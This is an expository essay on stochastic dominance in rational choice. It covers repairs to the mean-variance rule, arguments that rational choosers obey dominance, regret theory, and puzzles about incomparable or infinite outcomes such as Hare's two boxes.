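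Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the stronger result that these scores also agree with second-order dominance. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* adds that when the weight is 1 and the means differ, the dominant prospect scores strictly higher. Under strict first-order dominance, finite means always differ, so the scores are never equal.

The free ticket with a prize of 200 has a mean of 20 and a semideviation of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so with a weight of 1 on the semideviation it scores 20 − 18 = 2. For a prize x with probability p, the score is p²x, which is positive and rises with both the prize and the chance of winning.

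Squaring the shortfalls, averaging them and taking the square root gives the *standard semideviation*, for which the same limit of 1 holds. The ticket then scores about 1.03. Without the square root, the penalty grows with the square of the stakes, as it does with variance, and the chooser can again refuse a gamble that cannot lose. For example, with a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared shortfall, a one-in-ten chance of 2,000 has a mean of 200 and a penalty of 360, so the chooser refuses it.

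Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that a rule using the ordinary standard deviation is also safe if no outcome is more than h standard deviations above its prospect's mean and the weight on the standard deviation is below 1/h. For the one-in-ten ticket, h is 3, so the limit is again 1/3.

One weakness of the absolute semideviation is that it can give a safer and a riskier prospect the same score. Compare an even chance of winning or losing 20 with a 0.01 chance of winning 1,000, a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000, and otherwise no gain or loss. Both have a mean of 0 and an absolute semideviation of 10, so their scores are equal, although every risk-averse person prefers the first or is indifferent. The tie does not violate first-order dominance, which does not rank this pair. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend breaking such ties by choosing the prospect with the lower standard deviation.

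*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, by Pavlo Blavatskyy, applies the same idea to utilities instead of money. The score is expected utility minus ρ times the average shortfall of utility below its expected value, where ρ lies between −1 and 1. A negative ρ describes someone who likes dispersion. The earlier argument for dominance still holds because an increasing utility function preserves the order of payments in each state.

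This version can describe choices that expected utility cannot. In the Allais paradox, people choose between

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, otherwise nothing

and then between

- C: 1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing
- D: 5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser chooses A over B only if 0.11 times the utility of 1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of 5 million, and in that case also chooses C over D. With a utility of 1 for 1 million, a utility of 1.2 for 5 million and ρ set to 0.7, A scores 1 and B about 0.997, while C scores about 0.041 and D about 0.044, which matches the choice of A and D. B's small chance of paying nothing counts heavily because that outcome is so far below what B usually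 pays.

### Throwing money away

*Monotone mean-variance* keeps the variance but lets the chooser discard part of a payoff before scoring it. At λ = 0.01, the score of the one-in-ten ticket peaks when the prize is about 55.6. Someone holding a ticket with a prize of 200 could reach that peak by promising to give away everything above 55.6. The monotone score is the highest mean-variance score the chooser can reach by capping the payoff.

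The best cap, c, is the level at which

2λ × (average shortfall of the payments below c) = 1.

For the ticket, this is 0.02 × 0.9 × c = 1, so c is about 55.6. The capped ticket has a mean of 5.56 and a variance of about 278. This gives a score of 2.78, so the chooser now accepts the free ticket.

The cap has no effect if no payment is above it, which is the case when the best outcome is at most 1/(2λ) above the mean. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, call the set of such prospects the domain of monotonicity. Their score equals the ordinary mean-variance score on this set. Outside it, their score is the best approximation to the ordinary one among scores that never fall when payments rise. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* calls their score the minimal modification that respects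 a rational ordering of investments.

The domain also gives users of the ordinary score a practical test. If every prospect on the menu has its best outcome within 1/(2λ) of its mean, the score cannot reverse a dominance ranking among them. This condition is easier to meet than the one for quadratic utility, which requires every payment to be below a fixed number, because the limit here rises with the mean.

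Money above the cap doesn't raise the monotone score. For a one-in-ten chance of a prize, the score is 2.78 whenever the prize is above about 55.6, so the chooser is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance of 60 and the same chance of a million. The score never reverses dominance, but it can rank two gambles equally when one strictly dominates the other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, using an example from the 2009 paper. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 in the same states. At λ = 1, the ordinary score is 1.25 for the first prospect and 0.56 for the second, so it ranks the worse prospect higher. The monotone score caps the payoffs of both at 2.5, which makes the prospects identical, and gives each 1.625. Wang and colleagues object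 that any rational person who faced this choice repeatedly would take the second prospect every time.

### Making every gain count

Under the ordinary score, a small extra payment in a given state has a weight of 1 − 2λ × (payment − mean), which is negative when the payment is far enough above the mean. For the ticket for 200, the weight is −2.6 when the ticket wins. The monotone score changes the weights so that none is below zero. The strict form that Wang and colleagues propose requires each weight to be at least some positive number, ζ, so that extra money in any state always raises the score.

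Setting ζ to 0.1 everywhere gives the ticket a score of 2.25 + 0.01x for any prize x of at least 50. The score now rises by 0.01 for each extra unit of prize, which is the 0.1 chance of winning times the minimum weight. The table below compares the rules at λ = 0.01, with a weight of 1 for the semideviation and κ = 0.02 for exponential utility.

| Value of a one-in-ten chance of | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
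|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | 2.75 | −16 | −800 |
| Mean − absolute semideviation | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Monotone mean-variance | 2.75 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Strict form, ζ = 0.1 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 12.25 |
| Exponential utility (certainty equivalent) | 3.26 | 5.17 | 5.27 |

Unlike the mean-variance rule, the repaired rules are not additive for independent gambles. Under the semideviation rule, one ticket with a prize of 200 is worth 2, but two independent tickets are worth 7.6 together. Under the monotone rule, one is worth 2.78 and two are worth 5.86.

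The strict form also requires the chooser to set a new number, ζ, and a careless choice can make the score violate stochastic dominance again. Wang and colleagues allow ζ to differ between states and prove that the score then respects *statewise* dominance, but this does not guarantee that it respects stochastic dominance. Suppose λ is 1, and ζ is 0.9 if a fair coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. A payment of 9 on heads scores about 4.05, and a payment of 10 on tails scores about 0.70. The second prospect strictly dominates the first because it offers the same chance of a larger prize, yet the score ranks it far lower. If ζ is the same in every state, the score depends only on the distribution and respects stochastic dominance.

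Replacing the ordinary score with the monotone or strict one would change little for many investors. Wang and colleagues find that when prices move continuously and investors can trade at any moment, the same strategy can be best under all three scores. In that setting, the best strategy under the ordinary score never leaves final wealth more than 1/(2λ) above its mean, and up to that limit the ordinary and monotone scores agree. In a single-period problem, where the investor chooses a portfolio once and waits, the best portfolios under the three scores can differ significantly.

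They can also differ for an investor who trades continuously but cannot commit to a plan. Under all three scores, the strategy that looks best today may not look best next year. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* therefore looks for strategies that the investor would have no reason to abandon later. Under the monotone score, such an investor puts more money into shares than under the ordinary one, and the gap narrows as the final date approaches.

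## Why should a rational chooser obey dominance?

The repaired scores are an improvement only if a rational chooser ought to obey dominance. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes the preference for dominating prospects as the "probabilistic extension" of the attitude that more is better. But an attitude to outcomes does not determine how to rank probabilities of outcomes. Economists and philosophers have connected the two in several ways, each with different premises.

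### Everyone who maximises expected utility agrees

If X dominates Y, every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing utility function finds X at least as good as Y, as the quantile construction proved. As an argument about rationality, this has two premises:

- A rational chooser maximises expected utility.
- A rational chooser prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) point out that an expected-utility maximiser obeys dominance if and only if the second premise is true of them. So once somebody accepts expected utility, their choices between outcomes that are certain commit them to dominance, whatever their attitude to risk. The argument also helps people who don't know their own utility function. Someone unsure whether the logarithm or the square root describes them better can still choose X over Y, because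 X has the higher expected utility under both functions.

The argument's weak point is its first premise. An investor who ranks all prospects by mean minus λ times variance does not maximise expected utility, and has no obvious reason to care that everyone who does maximise it would choose differently. A good argument against this investor has to start from a premise they might accept.

### Drawing a card

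In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell starts from statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. In his example, someone draws a card from a well-shuffled deck, and the prize is a scooter.

| Gamble | Diamond | Heart | Club | Spade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | scooter | scooter | nothing | nothing |
| Diamond | scooter | nothing | nothing | nothing |
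| Club | nothing | nothing | scooter | nothing |

The red gamble statewise dominates the diamond gamble, but not the club gamble, which does better if the card is a club. To compare red with club, Russell adds the principle that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good. The comparison then takes three steps.

1. Red is at least as good as diamond, by statewise dominance.
2. Diamond and club both give a one-in-four chance of the scooter, so they are equally good.
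3. Red is therefore at least as good as club, by transitivity.

The same reasoning works for any two prospects that pay money. If X dominates Y, the quantile construction gives a copy of each, with the same distribution as the original, such that X's copy never pays less than Y's. X is as good as its copy, X's copy is at least as good as Y's, and Y's copy is as good as Y, so X is at least as good as Y. The chooser must be willing to compare the copies, even if nobody offers them for sale.

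To conclude that red is strictly better than club, we need a slightly stronger premise. If one prospect is certain to do at least as well as another, and the reverse is not certain, the first must be strictly better. By this premise, red is strictly better than diamond, because the card might be a heart.

Russell defends statewise dominance by considering what could count for or against each gamble. Any point in favour of diamond is at least as strong a point in favour of red, and any point against red is at least as strong a point against diamond. Red is therefore at least as good as diamond, however the chooser weighs these points.

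The argument for the equivalence principle is that each suit makes up a quarter of the deck, so it shouldn't matter which suit wins. This is plausible only if the description of each outcome includes everything the chooser cares about. Suppose a friend has promised the player a helmet if the card is a diamond. The diamond gamble then offers a one-in-four chance of both a scooter and a helmet, while the club gamble never brings both. The two gambles are no longer stochastically equivalent, so the principle does not imply that they are equally good.

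Unlike the unanimity argument, this one does not use expected utility. Anyone who rejects dominance must also reject statewise dominance, the equivalence principle or transitivity, or refuse to compare the copies.

### Improving one branch at a time

Another argument uses the *independence axiom*. If one prospect is at least as good as another, the axiom requires this to remain true after we mix each with the same third prospect in the same proportions. In the usual defence, which Machina gives, the chooser gets the third prospect if a coin, which may be biased, lands tails. Before the toss, they must say which of the other two they want if it lands heads. Their answer matters only on heads, when they face the original choice, so they should answer as they would have without the coin.

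If a chooser prefers more money to less and their preferences satisfy independence and transitivity, they must obey dominance when choosing between prospects with finitely many outcomes. The ten numbered tickets that paired Y with X illustrate the derivation.

1. Ticket 3 pays 0 under Y. A certain 10 is better than a certain 0, so by independence, raising this payment to 10 and leaving the other nine tickets alone gives a better prospect. This is H, the prospect halfway from Y to X.
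2. Tickets 6 and 7 pay 10 under H. A certain 20 is better than a certain 10, so raising these two payments to 20 gives a better prospect again. This is X.
3. X is better than H and H is better than Y, so X is better than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes that the chooser can rank every pair of prospects, but this derivation does not. Each step begins with a preference between two certain amounts, so the chooser need not, for example, rank X against a certain 5. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, works with preferences that need only be transitive and rank everything as at least as good as itself. He notes that independence implies dominance, which is the weaker condition.

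The argument has a hidden premise that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good. Anyone who uses independence in this form has already assumed this, because this form is about probability distributions. The tickets only help us keep track of the probabilities.

Independence is also controversial. In the Allais paradox, people commonly choose the certain million and then the 10% chance of five million, which violates it. Machina reports that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected-utility theory, made the same choices when he first saw the problem and later decided they were a mistake. But in three experiments where people read arguments on both sides, their choices did not shift predominantly towards expected utility.

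The derivation of dominance needs very little of the axiom, because each step only replaces a certain amount in one branch with a larger certain amount. In the Allais paradox, the options differ in a branch where one gives a certain amount and the other a gamble. Machina suggests that people become less willing to gamble in one branch when the other branch would have made them rich. That may be a reason to prefer a safe million to a risky five million, but it is no reason to prefer 10 to 20, so someone with Allais's preferences can accept every step of the derivation.

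Such a weak premise has the drawback of being close to the conclusion. Each replacement produces a prospect that dominates the one before it, so anyone who doubts dominance can doubt a replacement too, but they must then say which one. An investor with λ = 0.2 gives Y a score of −2, H a score of 1.2 and X a score of 0.8. This investor welcomes the change from Y to H, which raises ticket 3 from 0 to 10, but objects to the change from H to X, which raises tickets 6 and 7 from 10 to 20, and it is hard to think of a reason for that objection other than the formula itself.

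### Dominance without expected utility

People who reject independence usually keep dominance. Tarsney and colleagues list several alternatives to expected utility that obey dominance whenever utility is increasing. But some early alternatives violated it, and the way economists repaired them shows what conditions a theory that distorts probabilities must meet to obey dominance.

The natural way to distort probabilities is to replace each probability p with a weight φ(p), multiply each outcome's utility by its weight, and add up the results. Suppose that one half has a weight of 0.42, certainty has a weight of 1, and utility equals money. An even chance of 100 or 101 then scores

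0.42 × 100 + 0.42 × 101 = 84.42,

while a certain 100 scores 100. The chooser prefers the certain 100, although the gamble never pays less and pays more half the time.

Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains the problem by gradually lowering the higher payment. At 100.5 the gamble scores 84.21, and at 100.01 it scores about 84.00. When the payment reaches exactly 100, the two outcomes merge into one with probability 1, and the score jumps to 100 even though the gamble now pays less.

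The opposite can happen if the separate weights add up to more than the weight of the combined probability. Suppose a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.15 and a probability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. A prospect that pays 100 with probability 0.1, 99 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing scores 29.85. If we raise the 99 to 100, the prospect pays 100 with probability 0.2, and its score falls to 25. To avoid both problems, the weight of p₁ + p₂ must always equal the weight of p₁ plus the weight of p₂. Wakker points out that an increasing weighting function can satisfy this only if it is a straight line, which means it doesn't distort probabilities.

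John Quiggin's solution, published in 1982, was to weight the tail probabilities instead. Under *rank-dependent utility*, the score of an even chance of 100 or 101 starts with the 100 that the chooser is sure to get, then adds the extra 1 multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting it:

100 + 0.42 × 1 = 100.42.

This is above 100, as it should be. For X, whose tail probabilities at 10 and 20 are 0.8 and 0.5, the general formula gives

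u(0) + φ(0.8) × [u(10) − u(0)] + φ(0.5) × [u(20) − u(10)].

For Y, the weights are φ(0.7) and φ(0.3). As long as φ and u are increasing, X scores higher than Y, however much φ distorts the probabilities. The same comparison works whenever one prospect dominates another, because the dominating prospect's tail probabilities are never lower than the other's.

Cumulative prospect theory, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1992, treats gains and losses separately. It weights the chance of gaining at least a given amount and the chance of losing at least a given amount. A dominating prospect is at least as likely to produce any such gain and no more likely to produce any such loss, so it again scores at least as high. According to *Exceeding Expectations*, the theory replaced the original 1979 version largely because that version allowed violations of dominance.

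Rank-dependent utility can also produce Allais's choices. Suppose winning nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and the probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and 0.99 have weights of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.95. The certain million scores 1, and the alternative gamble scores 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.98. The 11% chance of one million scores 0.16, and the 10% chance of five million scores 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18. The chooser therefore violates independence but never violates dominance.

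Theorists who give up independence therefore have to assume dominance separately. *Deriving Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Through Probabilistic Consistency* describes how Mohammed Abdellaoui derived rank-dependent utility in 2002 from dominance, a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a consistency condition on probabilities that is weaker than independence.

### Is dislike of variance just a taste?

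A defender of the mean-variance score might say that disliking variance, like liking money, is a taste, and that tastes can't be irrational. On this view, refusing a free lottery ticket because it adds variance is no more irrational than refusing a free olive because you dislike olives.

This defender accepts the equivalence principle, since the score depends only on the distribution, but rejects statewise dominance. Accepting the ticket leaves them with either nothing or the prize, and refusing it leaves them with nothing for certain, so no result of refusing is better than any result of accepting.

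*Exceeding Expectations* replies that no feature of a dominated option can justify choosing it over the option that dominates it, because however well the dominated option might turn out, the other is at least as likely to turn out at least that well. This argument works against any reason that refers to how things might turn out. But a defender of the mean-variance rule can answer that they value low variance, which is a feature of the whole prospect and not of any outcome.

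The dislike may come from anxiety about waiting for the draw, which the person would pay 15 to avoid. Accepting a ticket with a prize of 200 then leaves them with the equivalent of −15 or 185, which does not dominate a certain 0, so they can refuse without violating dominance. But suppose a friend enters them in the lottery without telling them, and they will hear about it only if they win. They feel no anxiety, yet the lottery's score is as low as before. Someone who still objects is objecting to a number that has no effect on anything that happens to them. That isn't a contradiction, but it is very different from disliking olives, which is a reaction to a taste the person experiences.

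Dominance is also compatible with disliking spread. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, Principi (2026) studies choosers who subtract a penalty for complexity from expected utility. He measures complexity as the average distance between a lottery's outcomes and the single outcome that best summarises them. Such preferences agree with dominance only if utility rises steeply enough relative to the penalty.

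In the simplest case, where utility equals money and distance is the difference between two payments, the best summary is the median and the penalty is a multiple of the average distance from it. Raising a payment of probability q by 1 raises the mean by q and the average distance by at most q, so if the multiple is 1 or less, the raise never lowers the score. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying 200 has a median of 0, and its mean and average distance are both 20. With a multiple of 0.5 it scores 20 − 10 = 10, so this chooser would accept it for free but would rather have a certain 11. The chooser gives up a lot of average return to avoid spread and still obeys dominance.

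A chooser can dislike variance and still obey dominance, as long as that dislike never outweighs the benefit of a larger prize. The mean-variance score breaks this limit once the prize is large enough, because its penalty for each extra unit of prize grows with the prize.

### Does it matter what the other bet would have paid?

*Regret theory* is a more serious challenge because it rejects the equivalence principle for a reason many people recognise in themselves. David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed the theory in 1982. In it, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option in the same state. Herweg and Müller (2019) show in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* that salience theory, a newer account in which large differences between payments attract attention, is a special case of regret theory.

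The conflict with dominance is easy to see with dice. Bets C and D are the two described earlier, and bet E has the same six payments as C but on different rolls.

| Roll | D | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

C and E both strictly dominate D. Suppose a chooser compares two bets by squaring the difference between their payoffs on each roll, counting it as a plus if the first bet pays more and a minus if the second does, and adding up the results. This makes large regrets count for more than several small ones. Compared with D, C scores 36 − 5 = 31, so the chooser prefers C. E scores 4 + 4 − 25 = −17, so the chooser prefers D to E, mainly because of how it would feel to roll a 6 and win 1 with E.

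Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, proves that regret theory in general requires violations of first-order dominance, rather than merely permitting them. The theory still satisfies a rule between statewise dominance and stochastic dominance.

*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) shows that the conflict disappears when the two prospects are independent. For the squared differences, this is because two independent draws from Y's distribution are equally likely to differ by any given amount in either direction, so the positive and negative terms cancel. Replacing one of them with a draw from a dominating X can only improve the total. For example, if C and D depend on separate dice, the total over the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls is 36 in C's favour, and the same is true of E.

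The usual reply is that if regret hurts, it should count as part of the outcome. Winning 1 with E while knowing that D would have paid 6 is worse than winning 1 without that knowledge. If we count it as a worse outcome, E may no longer dominate D, in which case choosing D doesn't violate dominance. *Exceeding Expectations* makes the same point about someone who would rather win nothing with one ticket than with another. If the preference is real, the values of the payoffs should already include it.

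This reply saves dominance but makes it less useful. An outcome now depends on which other bets were available, so nobody can rank two prospects from their payments alone. And if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates dominance, no choice will count as a violation. We therefore need independent evidence that the regret is real. One test is to pay the winnings into an account that receives many other payments, so the chooser never learns the roll or the amount won. A chooser who cares about the feeling of regret should then switch to E, because they will not find out what D would have paid.

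Someone who would still choose D rejects the equivalence principle, and this can lead to cyclic preferences. For example, three bets on three equally likely cards might pay 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so that all three have the same distribution. Suppose the chooser compares two bets by adding up the squared differences in payoff, counting losses as negative. Then 1-2-3 beats 2-3-1, because it pays 1 less on two cards but 2 more on the other, for a total of 4 − 2 = 2. By the same calculation, 2-3-1 beats 3-1-2, and 3-1-2 beats 1-2-3.

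If this chooser holds 2-3-1, they will pay 0.1 to swap it for 1-2-3, another 0.1 to swap that for 3-1-2, and another 0.1 to get back to 2-3-1. They end up with the bet they started with and 0.3 less, whichever card comes up. The example shows that rejecting equivalence can mean giving up transitivity as well, and that a series of swaps that each look like an improvement can leave the chooser worse off in every state. It doesn't prove that the chooser is irrational, because a chooser who foresees all three offers can refuse the first.

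Philosophers have also rejected equivalence for reasons other than regret. Russell cites some who reject it for incomparable or infinite outcomes, where even the definition of dominance needs more care.

### Why this is not yet a complete rule

For ordinary amounts of money, the arguments make a strong case that a rational chooser never picks an option that another available option dominates. *Exceeding Expectations* calls this requirement "almost entirely uncontroversial" among theorists of rational choice. The requirement rules out the mean-variance score as a rule for all prospects, but not for a restricted menu on which the score and dominance never conflict.

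None of the arguments shows that every undominated option is a reasonable choice. Suppose a rescuer cares only about saving lives and values all lives equally. One plan saves 1,000 people with probability 0.5, and another saves 10 people with probability 0.51. The first plan does not dominate the second, because the second has a slightly higher chance of saving at least one person. Almost everyone would think it wrong to choose the second plan, but dominance alone does not rule it out.

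For a single choice between two prospects, expected-utility theory permits everything that dominance permits, unless we assume more about the utility function than that it is increasing. This is because, if one prospect does not dominate another with a different distribution, some increasing utility function favours the second. The two theories differ when we consider several choices together. Dominance permits making both of Allais's choices, but no expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer the chosen option in both cases.

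## Does dominance hold for incomparable or infinite outcomes?

The prospects so far have paid money or had outcomes that can be ranked from worst to best, but some choices do not fit this pattern. A graduate may think neither law nor poetry the better career without thinking them equally good, and a gamble may offer such large prizes that its mean is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods and infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility. Dominance does not depend on expected utility, but it also faces problems in both cases.

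### Why numbers are a special case

Russell argues that checking dominance one outcome at a time works for money because of how numbers are ordered. Any two numbers are comparable, since either one is larger or they are equal. There is also a fraction between any two different numbers, and the fractions are *countable*, meaning they can all be put in a single numbered list.

Any two amounts can be compared, so every standard that a payment might have to meet is a cut-off point on the line. Cut-offs at the fractions are enough to determine the whole distribution, and there are only countably many of them. This matters because probabilities add up reliably only over countable lists.

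Other kinds of value may lack these features. Many philosophers think some outcomes are incomparable. And if infinitely many generations all count equally, and helping some without harming others is always an improvement, then no countable set of outcomes lies densely among the rest.

Russell's argument for dominance relied on copies of the two prospects in which the better one never turns out worse. Such copies may not exist for outcomes other than money.

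### Two coffee shops

In Russell's main example, Inga wants to write in a coffee shop that has good coffee and a quiet room. She finds these goods incomparable, but having both is better than having one, and having one is better than having neither. The Percolator offers both whenever it is open, but one time in three its owner has closed it without warning, and Inga loses most of her writing day. Quixote's is always open, but one time in three the barista burns the coffee, and one time in three a church group fills the room.

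| Outcome | Percolator: chance of exactly this | Quixote's: chance of exactly this | Percolator: chance of this or better | Quixote's: chance of this or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee only | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Quiet only | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two columns, the Percolator is better than Quixote's in the first row and equal to it in the others, so it strictly dominates Quixote's by the usual definition.

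Yet Inga may have good reason to choose Quixote's. Suppose a lost day is far worse than burnt coffee or noise, and having both goods is only slightly better than having one. We could assign 0 to having neither good, 10 to having both, and 8 and 9 to the two single goods, in either order. The Percolator then averages about 6.7 and Quixote's 9.

There are also no suitable copies, because the Percolator leaves Inga with neither good one time in three and Quixote's never does. However we pair up the two shops' results, the Percolator turns out worse at least a third of the time. Russell's example therefore refutes a claim that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran made in 2014 and others repeated, that a dominating prospect can always be made statewise dominant by changing which states bring which outcomes.

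The usual definition fails because it ignores Inga's chance of getting *at least one* of the two goods, which is not the chance of getting something at least as good as any single outcome. Russell fixes this by comparing the prospects' chances of yielding an outcome in each *upward-closed* set, meaning a set that contains everything at least as good as any of its members.

| Upward-closed set | Percolator | Quixote's |
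|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both, coffee only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, quiet only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, coffee only, quiet only | 2/3 | 1 |
| All four outcomes | 1 | 1 |

Each shop is now ahead in one row, so neither dominates. This is the right result, because Inga's choice depends on how much the outcomes matter to her. If both goods together were worth 10 and the single goods only 1 and 2, the Percolator would be better, by about 6.7 to 4.3. For money the repair changes nothing, because an upward-closed set of amounts is always everything above some cut-off, with or without the cut-off itself.

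### More outcomes than a list can hold

In Russell's second example, all outcomes are comparable, but Hell and Heaven each have uncountably many circles. Hell has no best circle, and Heaven has no worst one. Sepehr is certain to go to Hell if he eats a forbidden fruit and to Heaven if he refrains. For each circle of Hell, eating gives him zero probability of landing in that circle or a worse one. For each circle of Heaven, refraining gives him zero probability of landing in that circle or a better one.

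If Sepehr eats the fruit, his chance of reaching any given circle of Hell or better is 1, and his chance of reaching any given circle of Heaven or better is 0. These chances are the same if he refrains, so Hell and Heaven tie under the usual definition. Comparing the chances of upward-closed sets gives the right answer, because Heaven as a whole is such a set, and his chance of reaching it is 0 if he eats and 1 if he refrains.

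But even a test based on upward-closed sets can fail to favor the better option. Lexy cares infinitely more about love than about money, and the amount of love in her life will be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She sees $100 on the ground. Taking it is plainly better than leaving it, but doing so doesn't change the probability of any upward-closed set. Each such set consists of all outcomes above some amount of love, plus perhaps some outcomes at exactly that amount, which have probability zero.

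Russell concludes that dominance should be defined by the common-states condition, which is only one of several equivalent conditions when outcomes are amounts of money. When both prospects have only countably many possible outcomes, comparing the probabilities of upward-closed sets gives the same ranking, so that test is enough for almost any practical choice.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

Even with the right definition of dominance, philosophers disagree about whether a rational chooser must obey it when outcomes are incomparable. The dispute began with Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). He considers people who have no preference between two things and still have none after one of them is slightly improved.

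Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and has no preference. They then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. This makes saving the father slightly better than it was, but does not settle the choice. If the two options had been equally good, any small advantage would have settled it.

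In Hare's puzzle, a coin toss determines which of two incomparable prizes goes into which of two closed boxes. The chooser then sees a dollar go into the right box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use careers in law and poetry as the prizes, which gives these results:

| | Law is in the right box | Poetry is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | law + $1 | poetry + $1 |
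| Take the left box | poetry | law |

Both boxes offer an even chance of either career, and the right box also contains a dollar. The right box therefore dominates the left, by both Russell's definition and the usual one. But however the coin landed, the chooser has no preference between the contents of the two boxes.

Hare gives two arguments for taking the right box. The first is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and the chooser knows of no reason to take the left box instead. The second compares the puzzle with a simpler choice, in which there is only one box and the chooser can take it with or without the dollar. Everyone should take the dollar in that case, and the possible outcomes have the same probabilities as in the puzzle.

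These arguments led Hare to *prospectism*, the view that an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences. However we fill the gaps between law and poetry, the dollar gives the right box the higher expected utility, so the left box is impermissible. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader (2017) also argues for using dominance when outcomes are incomparable.

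### The case for allowing either box

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, disagrees, arguing that expected value matters only as a guide to getting valuable outcomes. If someone is certain that neither option will turn out better than the other, she considers it an "expected-value fetish" for a theory to still require one of them.

In Schoenfield's example, a donor must deliver cash to either a meals program or an arts program, whose benefits are incomparable. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Prospectism requires the donor to drive east. Schoenfield thinks either direction is permissible, because the donor knows that driving east will turn out no better overall than driving west. She suggests that driving west may seem wrong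 only because it would reveal a bad character.

Bales and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any option that in every state is no worse than the alternatives. They also answer both of Hare's arguments.

They answer the argument about reasons with another pair of boxes. A person who has lost everything in a fire will get a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual-clothes shop. The person finds the vouchers incomparable, but would much prefer the casual voucher together with a free suit to anything else on offer.

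| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit voucher + suit + $1 | casual voucher + $1 |
| Left box | casual voucher + suit | suit voucher |

Each box offers an even chance of either voucher and an even chance of a suit, and only the right box adds a dollar. If we count these reasons separately, the right box is better. But the person should take the left box because it offers an even chance of the combination they want most.

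This is a good objection to counting reasons one by one, but it does not affect the argument from dominance. The right box does not dominate the left here, because it has no chance of giving anything as good as the casual voucher with a suit.

Bales and colleagues answer the one-box argument by pointing out that the dollar improves the result in every state, so it is worth taking whatever the odds. In the two-box puzzle, however, the case for the right box requires exactly even odds. If the chance that law is in the right box rises to 51%, the left box is more likely to hold poetry, and dominance no longer ranks the boxes.

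### Replies on behalf of dominance

Francis and Gustafsson question whether certainty about how two options will finally compare should settle the choice between them. Suppose one ticket pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails. The chooser knows they will not be indifferent between the tickets once they see the coin, but this doesn't imply that they should prefer one now.

Suppose one job package offers $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and the alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. An employee may have no preference between the first package and either result of the toss. But the toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so an employee who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amounts has good reason to prefer the certain package. The employee can reasonably prefer it while knowing that it will not turn out better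 overall.

The same reasoning applies to the careers. The left box is more fulfilling than the right if it contains poetry and less fulfilling if it contains law, and these possibilities balance exactly. The financial differences would balance too, except that the right box has an extra dollar.

Francis and Gustafsson also warn against a stronger principle, which Bales and colleagues find plausible. It *requires* an option that is never worse and sometimes better, even if the two are incomparable in the remaining states. Let law+ be a legal career with a small bonus, and consider three equally likely cards:

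| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | law+ | poetry | law |
| Second gamble | law | law+ | poetry |
| Third gamble | poetry | law | law+ |

The first gamble is better than the second on card 1 and incomparable with it on the other cards, so the principle favours the first. The principle also favours the second over the third and the third over the first, which creates a cycle. Competitiveness only permits choices, so it does not produce this cycle.

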